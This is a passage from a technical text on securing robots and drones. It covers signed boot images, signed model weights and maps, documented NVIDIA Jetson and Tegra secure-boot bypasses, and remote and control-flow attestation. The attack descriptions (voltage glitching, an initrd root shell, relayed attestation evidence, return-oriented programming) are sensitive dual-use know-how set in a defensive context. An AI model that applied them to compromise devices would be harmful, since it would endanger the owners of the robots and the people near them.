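The manufacturer also has to decide what happens when a check fails. By default the read fails, but dm-verity can also restart or halt the computer, which could be dangerous if a drone is in the air and depends on that computer for navigation. Another option checks each data block only the first time the system reads it. This saves processor time but misses changes made to the disk while the robot is running.

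The main limitation of dm-verity is that it works only on read-only disks, so logs, recorded video, new maps and downloaded programs need a separate writable area, which the hash tree does not cover.

### Model weights, maps and containers

A robot's neural networks often change more frequently than its operating system. Their learned parameters, called *weights*, may fill several gigabytes, and a company that retrains a model every week won't want to replace the whole system image each time. Many robots also run programs in *containers*, which package each program with the libraries it needs. Weights and containers stored in the writable area need their own signatures.

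The manufacturer can sign a short list, or *manifest*, that gives each file's name, version, hash and intended robot model. Before loading a file, the robot checks the manifest's signature, hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. The version and robot model matter because an attacker may have genuine but unsuitable files, such as last year's obstacle detector or weights for a robot with different cameras. The robot must also load the same bytes it checked, or an attacker could swap the file between the check and the load.

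The onboard computer has to check a model file's signature before opening the file. Some model formats, including those based on Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. An attacker who changes the weights may therefore be able to run code on the robot as well as alter its perception. The checking program and its public key should be in the read-only root file system, because an intruder who can edit the program can remove the check.

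Hashing an 8 GB model at 1 GB per second adds eight seconds to start-up. A manufacturer that can't accept the delay can put each model release in its own read-only image with dm-verity, which checks the blocks as they load.

Maps are harder to protect because robots change them in normal use. A warehouse robot may receive a map with forbidden zones and then add the pallets it encounters. The manufacturer or fleet operator can sign the forbidden zones and keep the robot's own additions in a separate file that cannot override them.

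A signature shows who approved a model file, but not whether the model behaves well. A manufacturer may unknowingly sign a model trained on misleading examples that someone slipped into the data, or one that fails to recognize people in poor light. Testing has to establish how the model behaves, and the signature then shows that the robot has the version the company tested. A signature also can't stop an intruder with root access from changing the weights in working memory after the check.

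### How Jetson boot chains have failed

Researchers have broken several of these chains, always with physical access to the device. The affected versions for the two numbered flaws in the table come from NVIDIA's vulnerability database entries, as reproduced by GCVE (2025) and NVD's *CVE-2026-24154*.

| Flaw | Affected products | What the attacker needs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault, 2021 | Tegra X2 and earlier chips | An open case and equipment soldered to the board | A newer chip |
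| USB recovery flaw, 2025 | All Tegra X2 chips | Access to a USB port | A newer chip |
| CVE-2024-0148 | Jetson AGX Orin before Jetson Linux 36.4.3; IGX Orin before IGX 1.1 | Physical access | Those releases |
| CVE-2026-24154 | Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor with Jetson Linux 35 before 35.6.4, 36 before 36.5, or 38.2 | Physical access | 35.6.4, 36.5 or 38.4 |
| Kaiser's initrd flaw, 2026 | Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor with Jetson Linux 35.6.4, 36.5.0, 38.2.0, 38.2.1, 38.4.0 or 39.2.0 | Physical access and an open UEFI menu | 35.6.5, 36.5.2 or 39.2.1 |

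#### The Tegra X2's boot ROM

The Tegra X2, launched in 2016, is the chip in the older Jetson TX2 module, and Tesla used it in its Autopilot computers. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) found that its boot ROM contains a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses for testing. The loader accepts code over a serial connection and verifies only a checksum, not a signature. Fuses disable the loader in the chips NVIDIA sells, but the researchers used a voltage pulse to make the processor's check of those fuses give the wrong result.

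The team first succeeded after about eight hours of automated searching. Once they had narrowed down the timing, they could open the loader in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges, copy the entire boot ROM and decrypt MB1. The equipment was cheap, but they had to remove capacitors and solder a transistor to the module.

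The pulse does not permanently change the chip, so the attacker has to repeat it after every restart. Bittner and colleagues argue that a small hidden circuit could do this without noticeably delaying start-up. They did not build one, but hackers had already sold similar implants for the Nintendo Switch, a games console with an earlier Tegra chip.

NVIDIA reproduced the attack and said all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For existing boards, it suggested covering the power connections with tough epoxy or metal shielding. This slows the attack, but an attacker targeting a single device could move the chip to a custom circuit board.

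A later attack on the same chip needs no voltage pulse once the attacker knows the flaw it exploits. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a December 2025 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, Katze describes using fault injection to copy the boot ROM from a development board and then finding a flaw in its USB recovery mode, which lets an owner reinstall software on a device that no longer starts. Katze used the flaw to run code at the highest privilege level, and the attack also worked on Tesla's Autopilot hardware.

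Difficult work on one board thus led to an easier attack on every device with the same chip. The flaw is in the ROM, so NVIDIA cannot fix it with an update. The chip is no longer in production, according to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026), but robots that contain one will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* had already reported a recovery mode flaw in older Tegra chips that also let an attacker run code before any protections took effect.

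#### Recovery mode on the Orin

In February 2025, NVIDIA disclosed another recovery-mode flaw, CVE-2024-0148, this one in the Orin's UEFI firmware rather than its boot ROM. Anyone with physical access could use it to load untrusted code. Heise online's *AI platforms* and some other accounts misnumber it as CVE-2025-0148.

NVIDIA has published few technical details. It classified the flaw as one in which a security feature appears to be available but the software does not implement it. That would fit a signature check that seemed to be on but did not run in recovery mode, though NVIDIA has not confirmed this. The official record lists only the AGX Orin and IGX Orin. In the forum thread *Vulnerability(CVE‑2024‑0148) On Jetson Orin NX*, a reply suggests that the smaller Orin modules may also be vulnerable because they use the same recovery mode, and advises their owners to upgrade.

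UEFI required another fix in October 2025. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists an authentication flaw, CVE-2025-33182, that affects Orin modules running Jetson Linux 35.6.2 or earlier. Version 35.6.3 fixes it.

#### A root shell from signed software

The flaws disclosed in 2026 are in the initrd, whose signature UEFI checks. The researcher Amichai Yifrach found that an attacker could change the kernel command line, the settings that UEFI passes to Linux. ABNewswire's *Th3_H1tchH1ker Breaks NVIDIA Jetson Orin Secure Boot* (2026), a press release for Yifrach's training company, explains that an invalid setting made the start-up script fail. The script then opened a root shell, which accepts any command, instead of halting. NVIDIA registered this flaw as CVE-2026-24154.

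Every program in this attack was genuine and correctly signed. Whoever wrote the script probably included the shell so that developers could repair a computer that failed to start, but it also gave control to anyone with physical access to the robot. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), a related flaw was that the initrd failed to disable the trusted application that supplies the disk key, so someone with the shell could request the key and read the encrypted disk.

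NVIDIA released fixes in March. In May, Kaiser, of the security company ONEKEY, found another way into a root shell in the repaired versions. The initrd read a disk-encryption setting from an unsigned file and ran part of it as a command, which is command injection, the same class of weakness as in UniPwn. The shell opened before the trusted application closed, so the attacker could again obtain the disk key.

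NVIDIA's fix validates the settings and no longer runs them as commands. When Kaiser published the flaw on 3 September, the 38 series, which runs on Thor modules, still had no fix. Owners who cannot update can block access to the UEFI menu by setting a password and removing the start-up delay. Kaiser also recommends burning the manufacturer's own OemK1 key into the fuses. This key protects the storage block that contains the menu settings, and an attacker can replace the block if the manufacturer leaves OemK1 at its default value.

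### Which flaws an update can fix

None of these attackers forged a signature. A flaw in the cryptography itself would be much worse, because an attacker could then sign software for any robot that relied on it. The flaw might also be impossible to repair, because a manufacturer cannot add a new signature type to a boot ROM that does not support it. The Orin's boot process accepts only one type of RSA key and two types of elliptic-curve key, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could break all three.

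The Tegra X2 attacks exploited the ROM that was supposed to apply the cryptography, without breaking the cryptography itself. Bittner and colleagues saw that leaked source code for another Tegra chip included repeated checks and other precautions against fault injection, but engineers have to build these in before the chip is made. After that, the owner can only restrict physical access or replace the hardware.

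The Orin's UEFI and the initrd are ordinary software, so NVIDIA could correct them with updates. In the initrd, signed code mishandled its input, so manufacturers need to inspect every setting and file that signed code reads, especially those an attacker can change without invalidating a signature. They also need to remove developers' shells from the robots they sell.

Installing the corrected version may not be enough, because an attacker who can write to the boot partition might put the old signed initrd back, as in the rollback problem of flight controllers. The manufacturer can block this by signing the new files with a new UEFI key and adding the old certificate to dbx. It has to install the newly signed files on each robot before it updates dbx, because UEFI will then refuse to start Linux on a robot that has only files signed with the old key.

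## Remote attestation of a single machine

An owner who has sent out a corrected initrd cannot tell remotely whether a particular robot has loaded it. Secure boot runs its checks inside the robot, does not report the results to anyone, and accepts any version whose signature is still valid. Remote attestation lets someone outside the robot decide whether the software it loaded is acceptable.

### Roles and messages

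The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has given the field a common vocabulary in *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The document calls the device that produces the evidence the *attester*, the party that judges it the *verifier*, and the party that acts on the judgment the *relying party*. The attester could be a delivery drone, the verifier its manufacturer's server, and the relying party a charging station that decides whether to let the drone dock.

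A typical exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the attester a *nonce*, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The attester collects hashes of its software, adds the nonce and signs the whole. This is the evidence.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with its reference values. It may also use *endorsements*, which are signed statements about the hardware, such as a manufacturer's certificate that a certain key exists only inside a certain chip.
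4. The verifier signs an attestation result. This can be a simple pass or fail, or a list of findings.
5. The relying party applies its own policy to the result.

Because the verifier and the relying party have separate policies, the same result can lead relying parties to different decisions. If the verifier finds that the drone's software is genuine but two versions old, the charging station might still admit the drone while a hospital refuses it.

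The result can reach a relying party in two ways. In the *passport model*, the verifier sends the signed result to the drone, which keeps it and shows it to each relying party. This suits a charging station with no internet connection, but the result may be hours old. In the *background-check model*, the drone sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The result is then recent, but the relying party must be able to reach the verifier whenever a drone arrives.

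A robot can also be the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues describe a use of attestation in which dangerous physical equipment accepts commands only from devices that meet its policy. Similarly, a drone could request evidence from its ground station before carrying out its commands.

Most robots contain several computers, and usually only one of them can reach the verifier. It acts as the *lead attester*, gathering evidence from the others and sending everything together. On a drone, this would be the onboard computer. The flight controller needs its own signing key, because otherwise an intruder on the onboard computer could forge the flight controller's evidence.

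*RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a common format for these messages, the Entity Attestation Token, which is a signed list of named claims. The simplest example in the RFC holds a nonce, a serial number, a number identifying the manufacturer, and the software's name and version. The same format can carry both evidence and results, and one token can contain others, so a drone could report on both its computers in one message.

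The nonce in a token must have at least 64 bits of randomness. If an attacker had recorded a million old answers, the chance that a new nonce matched one of them would be about 1 in 18 trillion. But the format sets no minimum for the security of the device itself. Some devices keep the signing key in a TPM and others protect it only with ordinary software, so a relying party needs to know how a device protects its key.

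### Measured boot

The hashes in the evidence usually come from *measured boot*, in which each start-up stage hashes the next one and records the hash before running it. A TPM stores these records in *platform configuration registers*, or PCRs. Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register, which combines the old value with a new measurement:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

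Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins the two values end to end before hashing. The registers that record start-up reset to zero only when the computer restarts.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example of the effect uses a toy function, the last three digits of 31 × PCR_old + measurement. The robot loads a bootloader, a kernel and a control program. In the altered case, an attacker has changed the kernel, which raises its measurement from 87 to 88.

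| Stage | Genuine measurement | Genuine PCR | Altered measurement | Altered PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 87 | 859 | 88 | 860 |
| Control program | 655 | 284 | 655 | 315 |

The control program is the same in both cases, but the final values differ because the change in the kernel carries forward. Loading the control program before the kernel would also change the final value, to 324.

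The toy function is too weak for real use. An attacker who had changed the kernel could also replace the control program with one whose measurement was 624, and the register would end at 284 again. SHA-256 prevents this in practice.

An altered stage can report false hashes for the stages after it, but it can't conceal its own alteration. For example, earlier code puts an altered bootloader's hash into the PCR before the bootloader runs, and nothing the bootloader adds later can remove it. No earlier code measures the code that makes the first measurement, so that code belongs to the root of trust. A TPM doesn't examine software itself, so it will record a false hash if the first measuring code sends one.

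Measured boot records a bad stage without stopping it, so manufacturers use it alongside secure boot. It can also cover unsigned settings. For instance, a verifier could have detected Yifrach's attack on Jetson computers if the boot software had measured the kernel command line as well as the programs.

### The signed quote

The verifier can't read the PCRs directly, and an intruder who controls Linux could send it any numbers. The TPM therefore signs a *quote*. In simplified form, with n for the verifier's nonce, D for a hash of the selected PCRs, and c for the TPM's clock and restart counters, the signature is

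s = Sign(sk, n || D || c)

The robot sends the quote with an *event log*, an ordered list of everything that the start-up stages measured. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then repeats the extend calculation for each entry in the log. If the result matches D, the log is complete and in the right order, and the verifier can compare each entry with the reference values. The log needs no signature of its own because any edit would change the result.

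Suppose an intruder saved a quote on Monday, while the robot was still clean, and altered the kernel that night. On Tuesday the verifier sends a new nonce. Monday's quote contains the old nonce, so the verifier rejects it. If the intruder replaces it with the new nonce, the signature no longer verifies. A new quote would have a valid signature and the right nonce, but it would include the altered kernel's hash.

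An intruder with root can request a quote from the TPM but cannot choose its contents. The TPM's attestation key is restricted, meaning it signs only data that the TPM generated itself, and the TPM will not sign outside data made to look like a quote.

Nonces require two-way communication between the verifier and the attester. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives for devices that cannot always do this. The attester can sign a timestamp, but then it needs a clock that an attacker can't change, and many trusted execution environments have none. A drone that set its clock by GPS would be poorly suited to this method, since a forged signal could turn the clock back. Alternatively, a server can broadcast a new identifier at intervals, and every device includes the latest one in its evidence. An attacker who delays these broadcasts can make a verifier accept evidence from before a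 break-in.

### DICE, for chips without a TPM

Many microcontrollers have neither a TPM nor room for one. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that defines the TPM, also designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or *DICE*. DICE needs only a secret unique to the chip, a small piece of unchangeable code and a way to lock the secret until the next restart.

Let D be the chip's secret, L₁ the first loader, L₂ the main firmware and L₃ an application. KDF is a one-way function that derives a new secret from an old one. The secrets form a chain:

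- S₁ = KDF(D, H(L₁))
- S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(L₂))
- S₃ = KDF(S₂, H(L₃))

At power-on, the unchangeable code reads D, hashes L₁, calculates S₁ and locks D. It then passes S₁ to L₁. L₁ hashes L₂, calculates S₂, erases S₁ and starts L₂, which does the same for L₃.

Each layer also derives a signing key from its secret and signs a certificate containing the next layer's public key and hash. To answer a challenge, the running software signs the nonce with its own key and sends the certificates. The verifier follows the certificates back to a key the manufacturer registered and reads the hashes they contain.

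If an attacker alters L₂, the chip calculates a different S₂ and therefore a different signing key, and the certificate from L₁ lists the hash of the altered firmware. The attacker cannot work out the old S₂, because L₁ erased S₁ before the altered firmware began to run.

An attacker who obtains S₁ can calculate the genuine firmware's keys and impersonate it. The manufacturer can recover by correcting the loader, L₁, because the new version has a different hash and therefore a new S₁, which the attacker can't calculate without D. This also changes the registered key, so the manufacturer has to register the device again. Designers keep L₁ small so that it rarely needs correcting. If D leaks, the only remedy is to replace the chip.

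In the thesis *Zero-Trust Security of Network Nodes*, Sisinni used DICE to give small networked devices their identities. Sisinni also built DICE into the firmware of Keystone, an open-source trusted execution environment for RISC-V processors, so that programs isolated there can attest themselves.

### Firmware TPMs on Jetson

A Jetson can use the *firmware TPM* that NVIDIA introduced with its JetPack 6.1 software, which saves the cost and board space of a separate TPM chip. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes it as a trusted application in OP-TEE.

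The firmware TPM gets its identity from KDK0, a 256-bit secret in the chip's fuses that should be different on every device. The boot software derives a series of further secrets from KDK0 and the serial number. The last step mixes in a random number from encrypted storage and produces the seed for the *endorsement key*, the TPM's permanent identity.

A separate TPM chip comes with a certificate in which its maker vouches for the endorsement key. A firmware TPM starts without one, and getting one later is difficult. If a robot in the field simply generated a key and requested a certificate, the certificate authority could not tell a real firmware TPM from a program imitating one.

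In the factory, the manufacturer chooses KDK0 and can calculate the endorsement key in advance. It obtains a certificate for that key, burns KDK0 into the chip and stores the certificate in an encrypted block of data paired with that chip. It has to burn KDK0 before the SecurityMode fuse.

This method has its own weakness because the secret exists outside the chip for a while. Someone who kept a copy of KDK0 and the random number could calculate the endorsement key on another computer and impersonate the robot. NVIDIA tells manufacturers to discard KDK0 after generating the certificate and the fuse data. Its key-generation tool can also give a batch of devices the same KDK0. A manufacturer that shipped robots with a shared KDK0 would bring back part of UniPwn's shared-key problem.

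NVIDIA's *fTPM Provisioning* now also lists an online method, in which the certificate authority checks the device's identity by exchanging messages with it. This method still requires the factory step, because the authority needs something to check against, such as a list of public keys that the manufacturer derived from each chip's KDK0, and the chip must already hold the matching secret. NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* also requires burned fuses for automatic provisioning at start-up.

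A TPM can work correctly and still hold no boot measurements. In the NVIDIA forum thread *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration* (2026), the owner of a Jetson Orin Nano got the firmware TPM running but found that the start-up PCRs all read zero, meaning the boot software had recorded no measurements. Such a TPM can still sign a valid quote, so a verifier that checked only the signature and the nonce would accept the robot without any evidence of what software it had booted. A support reply adds that the measurements of MB2, the trusted operating system and UEFI all go into a single register, PCR0. The verifier therefore needs the event log to tell which of them has changed.

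The firmware TPM also relies on secure boot. Without it, an attacker could replace OP-TEE with a version that reports any PCR values the attacker chooses. A separate TPM chip keeps its keys even if OP-TEE is compromised, but it communicates with the processor over wires on the circuit board. An attacker who opens the case may be able to reset the TPM without resetting the processor, then send it the measurements of a clean boot.

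### Hardware, hybrid and timing-based attestation

TPMs use dedicated hardware or an isolated part of a large processor. Researchers have also designed attestation for much simpler chips, with little or no added hardware.

SMART, a design that Eldefrawy and colleagues published in 2012, stores the attestation program and a secret key in read-only memory. A small circuit on the memory bus lets the processor read the key only while running that program. The processor must enter the program at its first instruction, so malware can't jump into the middle, and interrupts stay off until the program ends. The program computes a message authentication code over the nonce and a region of memory, erases its working data and returns the result.

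VRASED, from 2019, follows the same plan and adds a formal proof. It describes the circuit's required behaviour in logical formulas, checks the circuit against them by computer, and combines it with a hash program that others had proved correct. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't tamper with the hardware, so it doesn't cover fault injection or attacks that open the chip.

SMART and VRASED examine memory when the challenge arrives, whereas a TPM quote describes what the machine loaded at its last start. The processor can do nothing else during the examination, which is awkward for a flight controller (see the section on the limits of embedded hardware). The verifier must also hold each device's secret key, so an attacker who copied those keys could forge evidence for the whole fleet.

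Researchers usually call these two designs *hybrid*, but the term has no fixed meaning. *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, 2026) also applies it to schemes that use TPMs or trusted execution environments, and reserves "hardware-based" for dedicated components physically separate from the main processor.

Purely timing-based attestation needs no secret and no special hardware. The verifier sends a nonce that sets an unpredictable order in which the device must read its memory to compute a checksum. Malware that has overwritten part of the memory must keep a copy of the original bytes elsewhere and redirect reads of the overwritten part to that copy. This requires an extra check on every read, and the verifier looks for the resulting delay.

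This works only if the verifier knows the exact processor and its clock speed, nobody finds a faster way to calculate the checksum, and the device gets no help from another computer.

Radio links make the timing measurement unreliable. Suppose the calculation takes 1 second on a healthy device and malware adds 10 per cent, or 0.1 seconds. The delay on a radio link with interference and retransmissions can easily vary by that much, so the verifier would either accept infected devices or reject healthy ones. A 20-second calculation would stretch the malware's delay to 2 seconds, but a drone can't suspend its control loop for that long in flight.

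The longer calculation also gives an infected drone more time to get help by forwarding the nonce by radio to a computer that holds a clean copy of the firmware. If that computer is ten times as fast, it finishes the 20-second calculation in 2 seconds and has 18 left to send the answer back. The verifier has no secret it can use to recognize the drone, so it cannot detect the substitution.

Timing is more reliable over a short cable, for example when a trusted onboard computer checks a flight controller in the same case. Wegscheider and colleagues also describe RealSWATT, a scheme for real-time devices that runs the checksum continuously on a dedicated processor core, which avoids interrupting the control loop but requires a spare core. They find that software-only attestation remains relevant mainly for old devices and the smallest microcontrollers, where the alternative may be no attestation.

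### What a valid quote establishes

A successful attestation may support three claims: that the answer came from the registered chip, that certain software was loaded, and that the machine is uncompromised now. The evidence for each is different, but people often treat a successful attestation as proof that the machine is safe.

#### The registered chip

The signature on a quote shows which TPM produced it, and the certificate shows that the TPM is genuine. But as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a manufacturer's endorsement covers every healthy device it has made. An attacker can buy one of these devices, so a fleet operator needs its own list of the machines it owns, with the key of each.

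The list also helps against *relayed evidence*. Suppose robot 17 is infected. It receives a nonce, passes it to robot 18, a healthy robot of the same model, and returns robot 18's quote. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the hashes are correct, so the verifier will accept the quote unless it requires robot 17's key.

Operators can go further by tying the evidence to the connection. The attester creates a key pair for an encrypted session and includes the public key in the data that the TPM signs. Another machine that forwards the quote doesn't have the private key, so it can't use the session. Wegscheider and colleagues describe research that builds such evidence into the handshake of TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic.

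Neither measure shows which computer is driving the motors. An attacker who can get inside a drone could install a second flight controller to fly it and leave the original connected to answer challenges. The original would respond correctly with its own secret key, so the operator could not detect the second controller from the key alone. The operator would also need seals, an inspection or evidence that links the attested board to the drone's actual movements.

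#### The software that was loaded

The event log is good evidence of what the robot loaded if the code that takes the first measurement is sound. The verifier also needs a list of acceptable hashes, which requires constant maintenance.

Suppose a robot has five components that are updated separately, and the operator supports four versions of each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 valid combinations and, if all five components are measured into one register, as many valid final PCR values. A verifier that checks individual log entries needs only 20 reference values. It must have the hash of a new version before any robot installs that version, or it will reject correctly updated robots. When a version is found to be faulty, the operator has to remove its hash, and robots still running that version will then fail attestation.

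The hashes come from several organizations because NVIDIA supplies some of a Jetson's boot software, the robot's manufacturer supplies more, and the fleet operator may add its own programs and neural networks. A common format would help, but the IETF's format was still a draft in March 2026, according to its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

Wegscheider and colleagues describe a proposal by Ott and colleagues that moves much of this work to the attester. The robot sends signed manifests from its suppliers along with the evidence, and the verifier checks the signatures instead of searching a large database. This makes new versions easier to accept, but a manifest for a faulty old version still has a valid signature, so the verifier also needs a list of versions it no longer trusts.

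An update can even change the TPM's identity. The newer edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* warns that moving from Jetson Linux 36.4.4 to 38.4 or later changes how the firmware TPM generates its RSA endorsement key, so the existing certificate no longer matches the key. The operator can keep the old firmware TPM, switch to an elliptic-curve key or issue new certificates. If the operator overlooks the warning, the verifier might no longer recognize the operator's robots.

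Anyone who can edit the reference values can make the verifier accept malware, so the verifier needs at least as much protection as the update server. The robot also needs to encrypt the evidence it sends to the verifier, because an eavesdropper can use a list of software versions to work out which known flaws the robot has.

#### The machine's present state

A quote from a measured boot provides little information about what has happened since the machine started. After an attack on working memory, such as UniBLEed, each new quote would still contain the hashes from the clean start-up, with a fresh nonce and a valid signature.

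The nonce dates the signature, not the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues give a way to limit the age of a measurement even when the two machines' clocks disagree:

age ≤ (t_appraised − t_nonce) + (t_signed − t_measured)

The verifier uses its own clock to measure the time between sending the nonce and receiving the answer, and the attester uses its clock to report the time between taking the measurement and answering. If a robot started six hours ago and its answer arrives two seconds after the nonce was sent, the measurement may be six hours and two seconds old. If the limit is one hour, the robot fails the check and has to restart. A drone can't restart its computers in flight, so the natural time for this check is just before take-off.

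Even when a measurement is fresh, the robot may change after the verifier examines it, and the relying party may continue to trust the old result until it expires. If results last for 30 minutes, an intruder who breaks in just after a check may be trusted for almost 30 minutes. Shorter lifetimes reduce this period only for changes that the evidence can reveal.

SMART and VRASED measure only current memory, so malware may delete itself before a challenge and return afterwards. Checks at unpredictable times make this harder. Other schemes tie a key to the machine's state. Wegscheider and colleagues explain that in AutoCert, by Khurshid and Raza, the TPM releases a private key only while the PCRs have the expected values. A robot that extends a PCR with an altered file therefore loses access to the key before the next check. The key also stays available if no PCR records the attack.

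Some researchers collect evidence of how a program behaves as it runs, including the path it takes through its code (see the next section).

Attestation can also limit how long an intruder stays on a device. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that restarts the device unless it keeps receiving fresh, favourable attestation results. This would counter an attacker who blocks new firmware, as Makris feared. On a drone, the restart would have to wait until the aircraft had landed, and a lost radio link could trigger it just as an infection would.

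### Why adoption lags

Wegscheider and colleagues reviewed 110 publications from 2020 to 2025 and describe the adoption of remote attestation in zero-trust systems as limited. They attribute this to gaps they found in research papers and IETF standards, but they did not measure whether those gaps caused it or ask companies why they had or had not adopted remote attestation. A single reviewer selected the papers, which may have biased the selection.

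They identify three main gaps. Detailed evidence can expose private information, especially when employees use their own devices for work. Companies own many kinds of hardware, which produce different evidence. Few systems connect attestation results to the software that manages accounts and permissions, so a good result may not affect who gets access (see the section on zero-trust access decisions).

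Privacy should be a smaller obstacle to remote attestation for a company that owns its whole fleet, although it matters for a robot vacuum cleaner in someone's home. Mixed hardware is a greater obstacle, since a single drone may combine an STM32 flight controller that has no TPM with a Jetson that has a firmware TPM.

Research has also concentrated on very small devices and simple evidence. Most schemes still rely on hashes of fixed files, and even those that record a program's behaviour often compare it with a fixed list of permitted values. These schemes are poorly suited to a robot's onboard computer, because it runs a full Linux system and changes its maps, logs and models as it works.

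A more ordinary obstacle is the amount of engineering involved. In the Jetson forum thread, a user had burned the fuses, generated the certificates and rebuilt the trusted operating system several times, but measured boot still did not work.

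## Attesting what a program does while it runs

An attacker can take over a running autopilot without changing any stored files. Suppose a drone's genuine, correctly signed firmware has a memory error like the one in UniBLEed. The memory the attacker can overwrite may include a *return address*, the location where the processor continues when a function ends. The attacker can change this address to divert the processor to another part of the autopilot, such as the code that releases a parcel. In *return-oriented programming*, an attacker chains many short pieces of the genuine firmware into a new program. The same flaw might instead let the attacker overwrite a variable, such as the maximum altitude. None of these attacks changes the firmware in flash memory, so its hash still matches the reference value.

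*Control-flow attestation* produces signed evidence of the path the processor took through a program. This evidence can expose a diverted jump, but detecting an altered variable usually requires separate checks on data.

A related defence, *control-flow integrity*, blocks forbidden jumps on the device itself, usually by stopping the program. Li, Wang and Zhang, in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that crashing the program is unacceptable in a machine that must keep responding to the physical world. With attestation, the verifier can choose a milder response, such as ignoring a drone's messages until it has landed.

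### C-FLAT: a hash of the path

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation for embedded devices. It works as follows:

1. The verifier divides the program into *basic blocks*, which are runs of instructions with no jump before the end. It maps the permitted jumps between them in a *control-flow graph*, then calculates a hash for each permitted path.
2. A tool rewrites the program so that every branch, call and return first goes through a short piece of tracing code.
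3. The verifier sends a nonce and names the part of the program it wants attested.
4. As that part runs, the tracing code reports each jump to a measurement engine in TrustZone's secure world. The engine updates a running hash, H_new = H(H_old, block).
5. When the program finishes, the engine signs the final hash and the nonce. The verifier looks for the hash in its list.

The calculation resembles the one a TPM uses for measured boot, but it covers executed blocks of code instead of loaded files. The verifier still needs an ordinary hash of the program, because an attacker who could replace the program could also remove the tracing code.

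Take a small program that flies a drone through a list of waypoints. Block 1 starts the program and block 2 checks whether any waypoints remain. If one does, the drone either flies straight to it (block 3) or goes around an obstacle (block 4), then returns to block 2. Block 5 ends the program. Block 9, elsewhere in the firmware, releases the parcel. The toy function from the previous section, the last three digits of 31 × old value + block number, gives these results:

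| What happens | Blocks executed | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| No waypoint | 1, 2, 5 | 28 |
| One waypoint, clear route | 1, 2, 3, 2, 5 | 53 |
| One waypoint, obstacle | 1, 2, 4, 2, 5 | 14 |
| Attacker diverts the program | 1, 2, 3, 9, 5 | 270 |

If the drone never has more than one waypoint, the verifier needs only three values, none of which is 270. Each additional waypoint doubles the number of routes through the loop. With up to n waypoints there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 valid paths, or 2,047 for ten waypoints and more than two million for twenty. A control loop that runs 400 times a second and contains a single two-way branch has about 10¹²⁰ possible paths per second, so no verifier could list them.

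C-FLAT reduces this number by treating a loop as a separate program. It starts a new hash for each pass through the loop and counts how often each result occurs. For ten waypoints it might report seven clear routes and three obstacles. Up to ten waypoints can produce only 66 different pairs of counts, but the counts no longer show where in the sequence the obstacles appeared. C-FLAT also matches each return with its call, because a function called from several places in a program must return to the place that called it.

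Counting helps less in a program with many branches outside its loops. Wegscheider and colleagues describe two later approaches. ISC-FLAT, by Neto and Nunes, sends a log of branch destinations, which the verifier uses to reconstruct the path. The log takes up storage and bandwidth. Chilese and colleagues use a neural network to classify execution traces, so the verifier doesn't need an exact match, but the classifier can make mistakes.

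Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi 2 running a medical syringe pump's control program, which has about 13,000 instructions. C-FLAT detected all three attacks they wrote. One used return-oriented programming to dispense liquid that nobody had requested, another corrupted the dose, and the third corrupted the table used to interpret key presses.

The reported overhead is only 0.03 to 0.13 per cent, mainly because the pump is slow. Attestation added 1.2 seconds to a half-millilitre dose that takes an hour to dispense. In a second test, on a temperature controller for a soldering iron, it added 237 microseconds to each pass through the control loop. The same delay would take up more than 9 per cent of the 2,500 microseconds available for each pass of a drone's 400 Hz loop, and a flight controller's loop is far more complicated.

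### Attacks that follow a permitted path

C-FLAT exposed an attack that changed a syringe pump's dose without making any forbidden jumps. The dose determines how many times a loop runs, so a verifier that knew the intended dose could detect the wrong count.

Corrupting a variable may not change the path a program takes through its code. Suppose an attacker raises a drone's altitude limit from 120 to 500 metres. The autopilot still compares its altitude with the limit and takes the "below the limit" branch, as it does on every normal flight. C-FLAT does not aim to detect attacks that leave the path unchanged.

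One response is to protect important variables with a *value check*. Each time the program legitimately writes to such a variable, added code saves a second copy in protected memory. When the program next reads the variable, the added code compares the two copies. If an attacker has overwritten the ordinary copy through a memory error, they won't match. *OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of check in a system that attests individual operations of embedded devices.

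The developer has to choose which variables to protect this way, since checking all of them would be slow. The check also fails if an attacker gets the legitimate code to write a bad value, because both copies then change together. A verifier can catch some of these cases by comparing the recorded value with an allowed range. This would flag a limit of 500 metres, but perhaps not a change from 60 to 100 metres.

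### DIAT: drones that check each other's data

Drones that fly together depend on one another's data. *DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three drones flying side by side on a search. One encounters an obstacle and needs its neighbour's position before it can swerve. It also needs evidence that the neighbour's software calculated the position correctly, and it must check that evidence itself, without a central server.

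Attesting the neighbour's entire autopilot would take too long, so DIAT attests only the software modules that handled the requested data. PX4 suits this method because its modules exchange data through an internal message system called uORB. An exchange between drones A and B runs as follows:

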